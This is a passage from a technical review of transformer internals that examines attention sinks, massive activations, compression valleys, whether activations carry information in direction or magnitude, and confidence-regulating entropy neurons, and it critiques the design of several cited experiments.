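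Attention weights alone can't show that a sink has this role. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) contrasts this role with broadcasting, in which many positions attend to a token because its value vector carries something useful to all of them. Both produce the same bright column in an attention map. Telling them apart requires measuring the sink's value vector after the head's output projection and comparing it with those of other tokens. A third possibility is a sink with a modest but constant value vector, which adds a learned bias to the output.

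### Tests of cause and effect

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause sinks by removing the first layer's feed-forward output from Llama 3 8B for the first token only. The token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. The share of heads with a sink at that token, normally 85 to 100 per cent in the layers after the jump, fell to zero at every layer. This is strong evidence that massive activations cause sinks in Llama 3 8B, although the researchers mention that sinks survived in some other cases.

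Mao and colleagues made a smaller change to Llama 3.2 1B. They altered a single coordinate of the first token at the input of the block that writes the massive activations. In tests on ten natural sentences, making this coordinate sufficiently negative removed the massive activations and reduced the first token's average share of attention in the next layer from 0.89 to 0.46. In a ten-token sentence, uniform causal attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29, so the remaining sink may be weaker than 0.46 suggests.

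*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares when massive activations and attention sinks form in three models. The largest jump in the first token's values came two layers before the largest jump in attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. Holding the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median had different effects on attention across models. The timing supports the causal account, but the strength of the link depends on the architecture.

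### Competing accounts of the origin

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one layer per model and place more emphasis on the normalisation before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3 4B, this is layer 7. The normalisation there gives the first token a much longer output vector than other tokens, because that token's large coordinates coincide with large gains. Removing this normalisation made the massive activation much smaller. Removing the feed-forward block instead let raised values appear for a few layers and then fade. This agrees with the quadratic account, which folds the gain into the weight matrices, and shows that some of the amplifier's strength comes from that gain.

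It is less certain that a single layer is responsible. For Qwen3 8B, Shi and colleagues also list layer 7, which contains block 14, so the two studies agree. For Qwen2.5 7B, they list layer 4, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues list blocks 8 and 10, which are in layers 4 and 5. For Llama 3.1 8B, they list layer 6, but Mao and colleagues found the first extreme write at layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because Shi and colleagues look for an abrupt increase in the activation, whereas Mao and colleagues look for a block whose largest output value exceeds both 100 and ten times the median.

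Mao and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the derivation. They compared SiLU's inputs and outputs for the first token. If SiLU(z) ≈ z, the cosine between inputs and outputs and the ratio of their norms should both be near 1. Of their six models, only Llama 2 7B came reasonably close, with a cosine of 0.97 and a norm ratio of 0.81. Qwen2.5 1.5B had 0.23 and 0.16.

They propose that one coordinate of the block's input acts as a trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894. In one example it was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the other four tokens. They then fed the block random vectors. Moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. If z is the trigger's value, they prove that for large z

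F ≈ z² · (α₁ω₁ + α₂ω₂ + …)

Each ω_j is the direction of a column of W_down, and each coefficient α_j depends only on the weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, one column accounts for 99.98 per cent of the squared coefficients. This column is concentrated in a few coordinates, so the output is too.

The two accounts are closer than the objection suggests, because in both, the output grows with the square of the input along one direction. If s points along the trigger coordinate, then (s·x)² is that coordinate squared. The SiLU comparison includes thousands of hidden units that contribute little to the massive activation. SiLU sets many of them near zero, which lowers the cosine, but the derivation requires SiLU(z) ≈ z only for the few units that contribute most to the massive activation. Mao and colleagues have shown that the assumption fails for the block as a whole in most of their models, but growth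 is still quadratic in their own formula. They also note that several coordinates or columns seem to be involved in a few models.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, look for the weights that produce massive activations. They give the model its start-of-text token, find the hidden units with the largest values in the block that writes the massive activations, and select the corresponding rows of W_gate and W_up. In Llama 3 8B, the rows for the top five units contain 0.0005 per cent of all parameters. Zeroing them raised average perplexity over three datasets from 8.2 to 122.7. Zeroing all the other rows in the same two matrices instead raised it to 21.0. In Llama 3 70B, the same two edits raised perplexity from 5.4 to 7,707 and 6.9, respectively.

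This block may mainly serve to write the constant, and the edit that keeps only five units preserves it. The experiment provides little evidence about how learning is distributed over the rest of the model, so a narrower reading seems safer than Oh and colleagues' conclusion that pre-training concentrates on these weights.

### What the constants might be for

Like tokens with massive activations, ordinary text provides a near-constant input. Tuomi studied the average normalised activation of ordinary text in Phi-2, excluding the first 16 positions. This average has a stable direction, and most hidden units in the feed-forward blocks have weights that point slightly against it, which keeps them switched off by default. In the middle layers, its contribution is 48 to 56 times as large as that of the bias parameters, which could also have kept the units off.

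Removing the component along this direction at layer 10 made about nine times as many hidden-unit activations exceed 0.5. Moving the component to a random direction while keeping its size had almost the same effect as removing it. Moving it to the average direction from layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with the original, had almost no effect. The units therefore depend on the component's direction, not just its size.

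Magnitude can still disrupt this mechanism through normalisation. A text of one repeated token made LayerNorm divide by a number 8 to 15 times larger than usual. At layer 8, the component along the average direction fell from 6.8 to 0.9. At layer 24, a typical unit was active at 79 per cent of positions, up from 9 per cent. This effect involves a different constant from the one that attracts attention, so it complements the account of sinks.

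*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that attention sinks and large values in fixed coordinates serve the same purpose, which is to scale down everything else. Both occur just before a step that makes its outputs share a fixed total. A large score at one token reduces the weight of every other token in softmax, and a large coordinate shrinks every other coordinate in RMSNorm. Small value vectors and small normalisation gains then keep the outlier itself from having much effect. This account matches the arithmetic above, but it explains only why an outlier would be useful, not which weights produce it.

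When many later tokens attend to the first token during training, their gradients, which determine weight updates, pass through its value vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) builds on earlier work suggesting that this concentration of gradients encourages massive activations to form. On this view, sinks contribute to massive activations during training, and these activations then support sinks in the finished model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes supporting evidence from V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients through the value vectors. V-scale suppressed massive activations, but sinks persisted.

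### Compression valleys

In the middle layers of many models, the activations of a text seem to collapse onto very few directions. Researchers call this a compression valley. To measure it, they form a matrix with one activation per row and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which describe how far the activations extend along successive perpendicular directions. The entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), p_j = σ_j²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

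With natural logarithms, H is 6.9 if the squared length is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, but 0.13 if one direction holds 99 per cent of it and the other 999 share the rest evenly.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that a single token with a very large norm is enough to produce such a valley, because the top direction's share grows with the square of that norm. In Llama 3 8B, removing the first token's massive activations kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5, whereas it otherwise fell to 0.02. They had to intervene at two layers in Qwen2 7B and at four in Pythia 410M. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In training checkpoints of two Pythia models, massive activations, sinks and compression all appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000.

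Gemma 7B's tokens start with large norms, and its early layers reach the same state by shrinking the norm of every token except the first. The valley depends on the ratio of norms, so it can form without any block writing an extreme value.

The researchers also propose that models work in three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and use attention sinks to limit mixing, and late layers refine each token for prediction. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers trained on activations do best at 25 to 75 per cent of the model's depth, where compression is strongest.

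A single token with an enormous norm is enough to produce the low entropy, so the low entropy alone doesn't show that the model has compressed the information in the other tokens. Classifiers might do best in the middle layers for unrelated reasons. A direct test would be to remove the massive activations and check whether the classifiers get worse.

### Removing one phenomenon and keeping the other

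Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one choice at a time. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the table gives the change in loss as the logarithm of the ratio of perplexities. They measured the share of heads with a sink on 64-token texts.

| Change | Perplexity | Change in loss | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
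| None (standard pre-norm) | 10.1 | 0 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise block outputs | 9.8 | −0.03 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalise block outputs, but inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | −0.01 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | −0.01 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate each head's output, depending on the activation | 10.1 | 0 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate each head's output by a fixed learned amount | 10.1 | 0 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
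| Use heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | +0.11 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 0 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | +0.05 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Three of these changes reduce massive activations but keep the sinks. Normalising a block's output prevents it from writing an extreme value in one step. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate can't shrink the others, and creating one is less useful. The model with DynamicTanh still used the first token as a sink, which shows that sinks don't require massive activations. None of the three changes increased the loss, and the small improvements could be noise.

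*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, however, reports that removing normalisation eliminates the outliers but reduces performance or makes training less stable. DynamicTanh may avoid these problems because it still limits large values, but a good result at 100 billion tokens doesn't guarantee stability in longer training runs.

Gating largely removes both massive activations and attention sinks. A gate multiplies an attention head's output by a number between 0 and 1. If the model computes that number from the current activation, it can switch the head off directly, without a sink. A gate with the same setting for every token doesn't help, as the table shows, and neither does one that depends only on position. One gate shared by all heads at a token helped only partly, leaving sinks in 31.2 per cent of heads. These results are good evidence that sinks mainly serve to switch individual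 heads off depending on the text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that gating also reduced massive activations in Pythia 410M and in a Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters.

Training models with the loss computed only at later positions reduced sinks but left massive activations very large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help a model predict from nearby words by letting heads ignore distant ones. However, they measured sinks on 64-token texts, which fall entirely within the first 1,024 positions, where these models were never trained to predict anything. The result would be more convincing if sinks were also reduced in long texts.

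### Remedies in released models

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned sink term. Each head has an additional learned score b that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token. If ℓ_j is the score of token j, its weight is

A_j = e^(ℓ_j) / (e^b + e^(ℓ₁) + e^(ℓ₂) + …)

The weights of the real tokens can now sum to less than one, so the head's output can be close to zero without the head attending to the first token. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations and first-token sinks in these models, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that the learned term is an incomplete substitute because it has no value vector, so it can absorb attention but can't add a constant to the head's output. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* summarises earlier experiments in which models with learned biases for both keys and values didn't form massive activations.

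Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use gated attention in their full-attention layers, and Gemma 2 normalises block outputs. These designs should produce fewer or smaller massive activations than a plain Llama model, but the gpt-oss case is a good reason to measure the activations anyway.

Remedies are harder to add after a model has been trained. When Shi and colleagues added gated attention to Qwen3 4B during fine-tuning, it scored 49.5 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 53.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried editing the massive-activation token just before attention, without further training. Masking the 10 per cent of its coordinates with the largest normalisation gains raised the average over five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, but masking all its coordinates reduced the average to 37.9. Masking the coordinates with the largest values cut accuracy on the science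 questions of ARC-Challenge from 86.7 to 29.1 per cent, close to chance. A model that has learned to rely on these constants performs badly without them, even though training could have produced an equally good model that didn't use them.

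## Testing whether information lies in direction or magnitude

To separate direction from magnitude, researchers can train three probes to find where a property can be read, or perturb direction and magnitude by equal distances to find which of them later computation depends on. The two tests can give different results because a probe may read a property that no later block uses, and a model can depend on a quantity that carries no information about the text. For example, massive activations are nearly the same in every text, yet some models perform badly without them.

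### Three probes on the same activations

The probe test uses activations h from one layer, each with a label such as toxic or non-toxic. It compares three linear probes on held-out examples, one trained on h, one on h/‖h‖ and one on the norm ‖h‖ alone. If only direction carries the property, the probe on h/‖h‖ should match the one on h, and the probe on ‖h‖ should do no better than chance. If only magnitude carries it, the probe on ‖h‖ should do well and the probe on h/‖h‖ should do no better than chance.

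The norm probe is essential because a linear probe on h is poorly suited to reading the norm. The norm is the square root of a sum of squares, which no weighted sum of coordinates reproduces. A linear probe can pick it up only if the activations share a common component and their projection onto it grows with the norm. Normalisation also leaves the sign of w·h unchanged, so for fixed weights w it can change a decision only through the probe's intercept. Close agreement between the first two probes is therefore weak evidence on its own.

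Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, ran this test on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the raw and normalised probes were within 0.9 percentage points of each other. The norm probes scored between 45.2 and 57.9 per cent, with an average of 51.9, where guessing between two equally common classes gives 50. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for two of the models:

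| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: h | h/‖h‖ | ‖h‖ | Gemma 2 9B: h | h/‖h‖ | ‖h‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6 | 81.1 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 53.4 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 48.8 |
| CivilComments | 84.0 | 83.9 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 46.6 |
| IMDB | 88.5 | 88.4 | 47.9 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 51.1 |

### How much the norm varies

If every activation had the same norm, dividing by it would change nothing, so the raw and normalised probes would agree whether the information lay in direction or magnitude. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore also measured how much norms vary, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They took activations at 75 per cent of each model's depth and averaged the results over ten collections of text.

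At the last token of the prompt, the coefficient was between 6.0 and 8.8 per cent in the six Llama and Qwen models, and 52.7 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Raw and normalised probes are therefore almost guaranteed to agree in Llama and Qwen, and Gemma is the harder test. On CivilComments, Gemma's norms varied by 81.7 per cent, yet the norm probe could not separate toxic comments from the rest. But Gemma's raw probes were much less accurate than the other models', reaching only 57.6 per cent on TruthfulQA. Two probes that barely beat guessing will agree whether or not the norm matters, so the sentiment results are better evidence for this model. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's norms vary so much because it normalises block outputs, but they did not test this.

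The coefficient depends heavily on which tokens it covers. Over all prompt tokens it was between 100 and 479 per cent, mainly because the first token's norm is so large. If 99 tokens have equal norms and one has a norm 100 times as large, the coefficient is 495 per cent. Over generated tokens it was 11 to 21 per cent in the six instruction-tuned models and 90 per cent in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated norms in seven models, using 40 prompts for each, and concludes that activations differ mainly in direction. The Gemma results show that this isn't true of every model.

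### What a norm probe can miss

A linear probe that sees only an activation's norm applies a single threshold, so it can only separate long activations from short ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has an example where this fails. In Qwen3 1.7B, activations had a mean norm of 1,636 when the model refused to answer and 1,665 when it answered correctly. The means are almost equal, but the standard deviations were 89 for refusals and 312 for correct answers. If both groups are normally distributed and equally common, a threshold midway between the means is right about 54 per cent of the time, while a rule that labels norms between 1,486 and 1,781 as refusals is right about 77 per cent of the time. Plotting the two distributions, or giving the probe the square of the norm as a second input, would reveal the difference.

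Results described as "near chance" can also include small effects. On TruthfulQA, the norm probe scored between 0.5 and 7.9 points above 50 per cent in all seven models. This could be a quirk of the dataset, since all the models were given the same questions. The datasets also cover only truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports that larger norms coincide with critical steps in a model's reasoning, which tests on these datasets would not detect.

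The norm does carry some information about part of speech. Vardhan and Teja trained the same three probes to tell six word classes apart in Pythia-410M, a task where guessing is 16.7 per cent accurate. The probe on the full activation was 82.3 per cent accurate, the one on direction 81.6 per cent and the one on the norm 29.7 per cent. By layer, the norm probe scored 33 to 40 per cent at layers 0 and 4, 19 to 20 per cent from layer 8 to layer 20, and 33 per cent at the last layer.

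In the same layer-by-layer results, the normalised probe scores 7 to 17 points below the full one, a much larger gap than 0.7 points. A fixed penalty on large weights may explain some of this gap. Dividing an activation of norm 20 by its norm makes every coordinate 20 times smaller, so the probe needs weights 20 times larger to produce the same scores. The penalty therefore constrains the normalised probe more, even if no information has been lost. Multiplying all normalised activations by one constant, such as the average norm, restores the scale without restoring the differences in norm.

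### Perturbations of equal distance

The perturbation test changes activations while the model runs and measures how much worse it performs. The difficulty is making the comparison fair, since there is no obvious sense in which a rotation by 10 degrees is as large as a rescaling by 10 per cent. Vardhan and Teja require both to move the activation by the same Euclidean distance δ. A rescaling of this size is

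h_mag = (1 ± δ/‖h‖) h

with the sign chosen at random. A rotation of the same size is

h_ang = ‖h‖ (cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · v̂), θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

where v̂ is a random vector of length one at right angles to h. The angle follows from the distance between two vectors of equal norm, ‖h‖√(2(1 − cos θ)), set equal to δ. For an activation of norm 20 and δ = 5, the rescaled norm is 15 or 25, and the rotation is 14.4 degrees.

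They applied these changes to every token at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They measured the model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which was 4.107 before any change. They also measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 200 pairs that differ only in subject-verb agreement, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Before any change, it did so for 89.5 per cent of the pairs.

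| Distance δ | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Ratio of losses | Agreement drop in points, rescaling | Agreement drop in points, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 33.5 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 36.0 | 22.1 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | – | – |

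Rotation raises the loss far more than rescaling does, but rescaling does far more damage to subject-verb agreement. Vardhan and Teja call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two injuries that each impair a different ability. They conclude that direction and magnitude have partly separate roles, and that magnitude matters more for syntax.

### Why rotation raises the loss more

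Scale invariance predicts much of the loss result. For an activation of norm 20 and δ = 1, rotation changes the next block's normalised input by about 5 per cent of its length, while rescaling leaves it unchanged. Rescaling affects the loss only by changing the relative size of later writes to the residual stream, by about 5 per cent.

The ratio of 42.9 falls as δ grows, because doubling δ from 1 to 2 multiplies the added loss by 4.7 for rescaling but only 2.7 for rotation. At large δ, the loss also approaches a ceiling. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, and rotation at δ = 10 already gives 11.2. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio at δ = 2 was 56.8, compared with 23.2 in the smaller model. Vardhan and Teja read this as a sign that direction matters more in larger models. But the larger model's activations have twice as many coordinates, so they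 are plausibly longer. If they are, the same δ is a smaller fraction of their norm, which alone would raise the ratio.

Perturbing eight layers in turn adds a further bias, because increases and decreases in norm can cancel, but random rotations in 1,024 dimensions almost never do. If the sign is drawn separately for each layer, 70 of the 256 possible sequences contain four increases and four decreases, which leave the norm roughly unchanged. The distances measured at δ = 5 are consistent with this. Eight steps of length 5, each randomly forward or backward along a line, end an average of 10.9 from the start, and the rescaled activations were 12.7 from the originals at layer 15. Eight steps at right angles to each other would end 14.1 away, but the rotated activations were 35.9 away, so the model had amplified the rotations. By the last layer, the distances were 38.9 for the rescaled activations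 and 123.8 for the rotated ones. Perturbing one layer at a time would separate the effect of a rotation from this accumulation.

The rotations were also in random directions, which probably understates how much some directions matter. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated only the component of steered activations perpendicular to the concept direction, by 0.2 radians (11 degrees). This preserved the norm and the alignment with the concept, and turned the whole activation by less than 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 15 to 21 per cent for random directions and by 32 to 43 per cent for directions along which activations vary most, although each figure averages only two cases.

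### Equal distances and unequal tokens

A fixed distance is a different fraction of each token's norm. Norms in the perturbed layers of Pythia-410M are typically 15 to 25, so δ = 5 is between 20 and 33 per cent of the norm for an ordinary token. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found that the first token's norm in this model peaks at layer 9, at 42.1 times that of other tokens. If the others have norm 20, a distance of 5 is 0.6 per cent of the first token's norm and turns its vector by a third of a degree. The experiment therefore barely changes the first token, which is the main attention sink, and shows very little about what its magnitude does.

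Short activations have the opposite problem, because the factor 1 − δ/‖h‖ shrinks an activation only while δ is smaller than the norm. At norm 15 and δ = 20, the factor is −1/3, which reverses the activation's direction. A test meant to change magnitude then makes the largest possible change in direction. Vardhan and Teja write that δ stays below the norm in all their experiments, but the range of typical norms they give contradicts this at δ = 20. Repeated shrinking can cause the same problem at smaller values of δ. For example, an activation of norm 20 reaches zero after four reductions of 5 if the blocks add little in between.

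This matters most for TinyLlama 1.1B, where the loss result reversed. At δ = 2, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the cause is RMSNorm, which TinyLlama uses in place of LayerNorm, but this is doubtful because both kinds of normalization discard a uniform rescaling. A simpler possibility is that TinyLlama's activations have small norms. Vardhan and Teja give norms only for Pythia-410M, but *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found norms in a larger Llama model to be 5 to 20 times smaller than in Pythia. If a TinyLlama activation had norm 1.5, shrinking it by δ = 2 would reverse its direction, while the matched rotation would turn it by 84 degrees.

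Short activations would explain why rescaling harms TinyLlama so much, but not why rotation harms it so little, since rotating every token's activation by 84 degrees should also ruin the model's predictions. Without the norms and the separate losses, the reversal is hard to interpret, and it isn't good evidence that RMSNorm models store information in magnitude.

Setting the distance to a fraction ε of each token's norm avoids these problems. The rescaling factor is then 1 ± ε and the angle is arccos(1 − ε²/2), so both are the same for every token, layer and model. For ε = 0.1, the norm changes by 10 per cent and the direction by 5.7 degrees.

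### Does rescaling damage syntax?

The agreement result is more surprising than the loss result, because scale invariance doesn't predict it. At δ = 5, rotation made the correct next token about 43 times less likely on average, yet the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 87.9 per cent of pairs. This is partly because the loss depends on the absolute probability of each token, while an agreement score compares two nearly identical sentences, so damage that lowers both probabilities equally cancels out.

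For the same reason, the agreement score is sensitive to anything that treats the two sentences differently, and the random sign in the rescaling may do so. Vardhan and Teja don't say whether both sentences of a pair get the same sign. If one sentence's activations grow while the other's shrink, the comparison may depend more on which change does less harm than on grammar. Suppose each sentence draws its own sign, so that half the pairs get opposite signs, and accuracy on those pairs is 50 per cent. If the other pairs keep the original accuracy of 89.5 per cent, the overall accuracy would be 69.8 per cent, close to the measured 69.1. The match could be a coincidence, and accuracy fell further at larger distances, but using the same sign for both sentences would easily settle the question.

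Vardhan and Teja instead explain the result by a link between norm and sentence structure. They measured each token's depth in the parse tree, which is its distance from the main word of the sentence, and found that it correlates with the norm at r = 0.142. This correlation accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance (0.142² = 0.020) and is highly significant only because there are about 12,000 tokens. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036 and rotation reduced it to 0.126. This difference follows almost directly from the design, because random rescaling scrambles the norms and rotation preserves them at each step. The difference doesn't show that the model uses the norm to find the subject of a verb.

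### The repair experiments

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja ran each sentence without perturbation, stored the outputs of the attention blocks and inserted them into the perturbed run. At δ = 5 this removed 28.4 per cent of the loss added by rotation, but only 15.2 per cent of the loss added by rescaling. When they stored and inserted the LayerNorm outputs of layers 8 to 15, the figures were 13.7 per cent for rotation and 29.9 per cent for rescaling. Vardhan and Teja infer that direction acts largely through attention, and magnitude partly through LayerNorm.

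The percentages are fractions of very different totals. The LayerNorm repair removed 0.49 of the 3.61 that rotation added to the loss and 0.20 of the 0.68 that rescaling added, so in absolute terms both repairs helped more after rotation. LayerNorm is also scale-invariant, which conflicts with the idea that it transmits the change in magnitude. The altered direction of the residual stream does reach the next LayerNorm, and inserting clean outputs partly reverses that change in direction.

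The results of the two repairs also seem inconsistent. An attention block computes its output from LayerNorm's output alone, so restoring LayerNorm's clean outputs also restores attention's. If both repairs cover the same layers, the LayerNorm repair restores everything the attention repair does, plus the feed-forward outputs, yet after rotation it recovered less than half as much. The feed-forward blocks may have been partly compensating for the rotation, so that restoring their original outputs reduced the recovery, or the two procedures may differ in some other way.

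The results only partly replicated. In Pythia-1.4B, the attention repair removed 23.8 per cent of the damage from rotation and 2.0 per cent of the damage from rescaling. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, rotation again raised the loss far more than rescaling did (32.7 times as much at δ = 2), but the repair removed more of the damage from rescaling (34.4 per cent) than from rotation (27.0 per cent). The evidence for separate pathways therefore comes from only one family of models.

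### Information that can be read and quantities that a model uses

The probe and agreement results in Pythia-410M appear to conflict. Direction predicts a word's part of speech far better than the norm does, yet rescaling harms agreement more than rotation does. Vardhan and Teja explain the difference by distinguishing what an activation encodes from what the computation depends on. This distinction is sound even if the agreement experiment is poor evidence for it, and other researchers have demonstrated it more directly.

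*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the tokens on the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a true-or-false probe for Gemma 2 9B into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features flipped 6 per cent when they mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent when they were chosen at random.

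Three probes are the right test of whether a monitor that discards the norm would lose access to a property. For the properties that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, it would lose almost nothing. Their probes can't show whether the model itself depends on the norm, but their steering experiments suggest that it does, since changing the norm affected fluency much more than it affected the steered concept. Matched perturbations can test that dependence, but they can't show what information, if any, the norm carries.

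Perturbing an activation towards a meaningful target is more informative than rotating it at random. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) changes a single activation once to help a model answer without writing out its reasoning. Rotating the activation further towards a direction associated with solving the task, at constant norm, raised accuracy from 54 to 85 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 56 to 86 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper also replaces the activation with the target itself, scaled to different norms. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 87 per cent from half to four times the target's own norm and dropped only at a quarter of it. Accuracy here clearly depends on direction, and varies little across an eightfold range of magnitude.

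Neither probes nor random perturbations can establish that a model uses the norm as a signal, in the sense that a longer activation means something different to later blocks. Vardhan and Teja propose patching direction and magnitude separately, which would test this. Given activations h_A and h_B from two examples that differ in the property of interest, the patched activation is

h_patched = ‖h_B‖ · ĥ_A

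If the model's answer shifts towards its answer for example B, the norm carries a signal that the model uses. If the output changes in some unrelated way, the norm only scales what the residual stream already holds. Because both norms come from real activations, the test also avoids the reversed and near-zero vectors that moving a fixed distance can produce.

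## Signals that networks carry in magnitude

Interventions have shown that networks use magnitude as a signal in two cases. Some neurons adjust a language model's confidence, and small recurrent networks store the order of a sequence as a set of scales. In both cases, the signal is the size of one component relative to the rest, so dividing the activation by its norm preserves it. The overall norm has also been linked to hallucination and uncertainty, and weakly to parse depth, but these links are much less certain.

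### Entropy neurons

A few neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward block have unusually large output weights but hardly affect the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. This is odd because training penalises large weights. Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons because raising their activation changed how spread out the model's predictions were. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the neurons change this spread.

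GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen input directions barely affect the logits. The matrix's singular values drop close to zero at around the 755th. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into the subspace spanned by these directions. Writing there can't favour any particular token, but it lengthens the activation, so the final normalisation shrinks the activation's other components.

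To see by how much, let h be the activation without the neuron's write, n the write, and W the output matrix with the normalisation gain absorbed into it. With RMSNorm, the logits without the write are z = √d · Wh/‖h‖. If Wn = 0 and n is at right angles to h, the new logits are

z_new = √d · W(h + n)/‖h + n‖ = z · ‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + ‖n‖²)

If ‖h‖ is 30 and ‖n‖ is 40, the factor is 30/50 = 0.6. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 for three tokens then become 3, 1.8 and 0.6, and the tokens' probabilities change from 87, 12 and 2 per cent to 72, 22 and 7 per cent. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats.

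LayerNorm behaves nearly the same way, except that its bias adds to each logit an amount that doesn't shrink, so two tokens with close scores could swap places. A write can also make a model more confident if h already has a component opposite to n, because the write cancels some of that component and shortens the activation.

### Evidence that models use entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss, once with the final normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change in loss was much smaller with the divisor fixed. About 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect passed through the divisor in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent did in Pythia and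 Gemma 2B. In Llama 2 7B, replacing entropy neurons' activations changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the top prediction.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activation limited the loss.

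Repeated text gives a stronger test, because models become very confident when they recognise a repetition. Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of ordinary text twice in a row. During the second copy, they stopped neuron 2378 from rising above its average activation in the first. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Its activation depended on induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Disabling three of these heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level during the first copy. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on this by studying the role of such neurons when the context conflicts with what a model learned in training.

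*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the entropy neurons in base models with those in versions trained further to follow instructions, which differ from the base models in confidence. The two versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That doesn't quite follow, because further training could change how often or how strongly a neuron activates without changing its output weights.

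Models also regulate confidence by direction. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons in the last layer that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In Pythia 410M, one of them lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. This moves the predictions closer to overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. These neurons act on the logits directly and don't need the normalisation step.

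### Why the signal is also a direction

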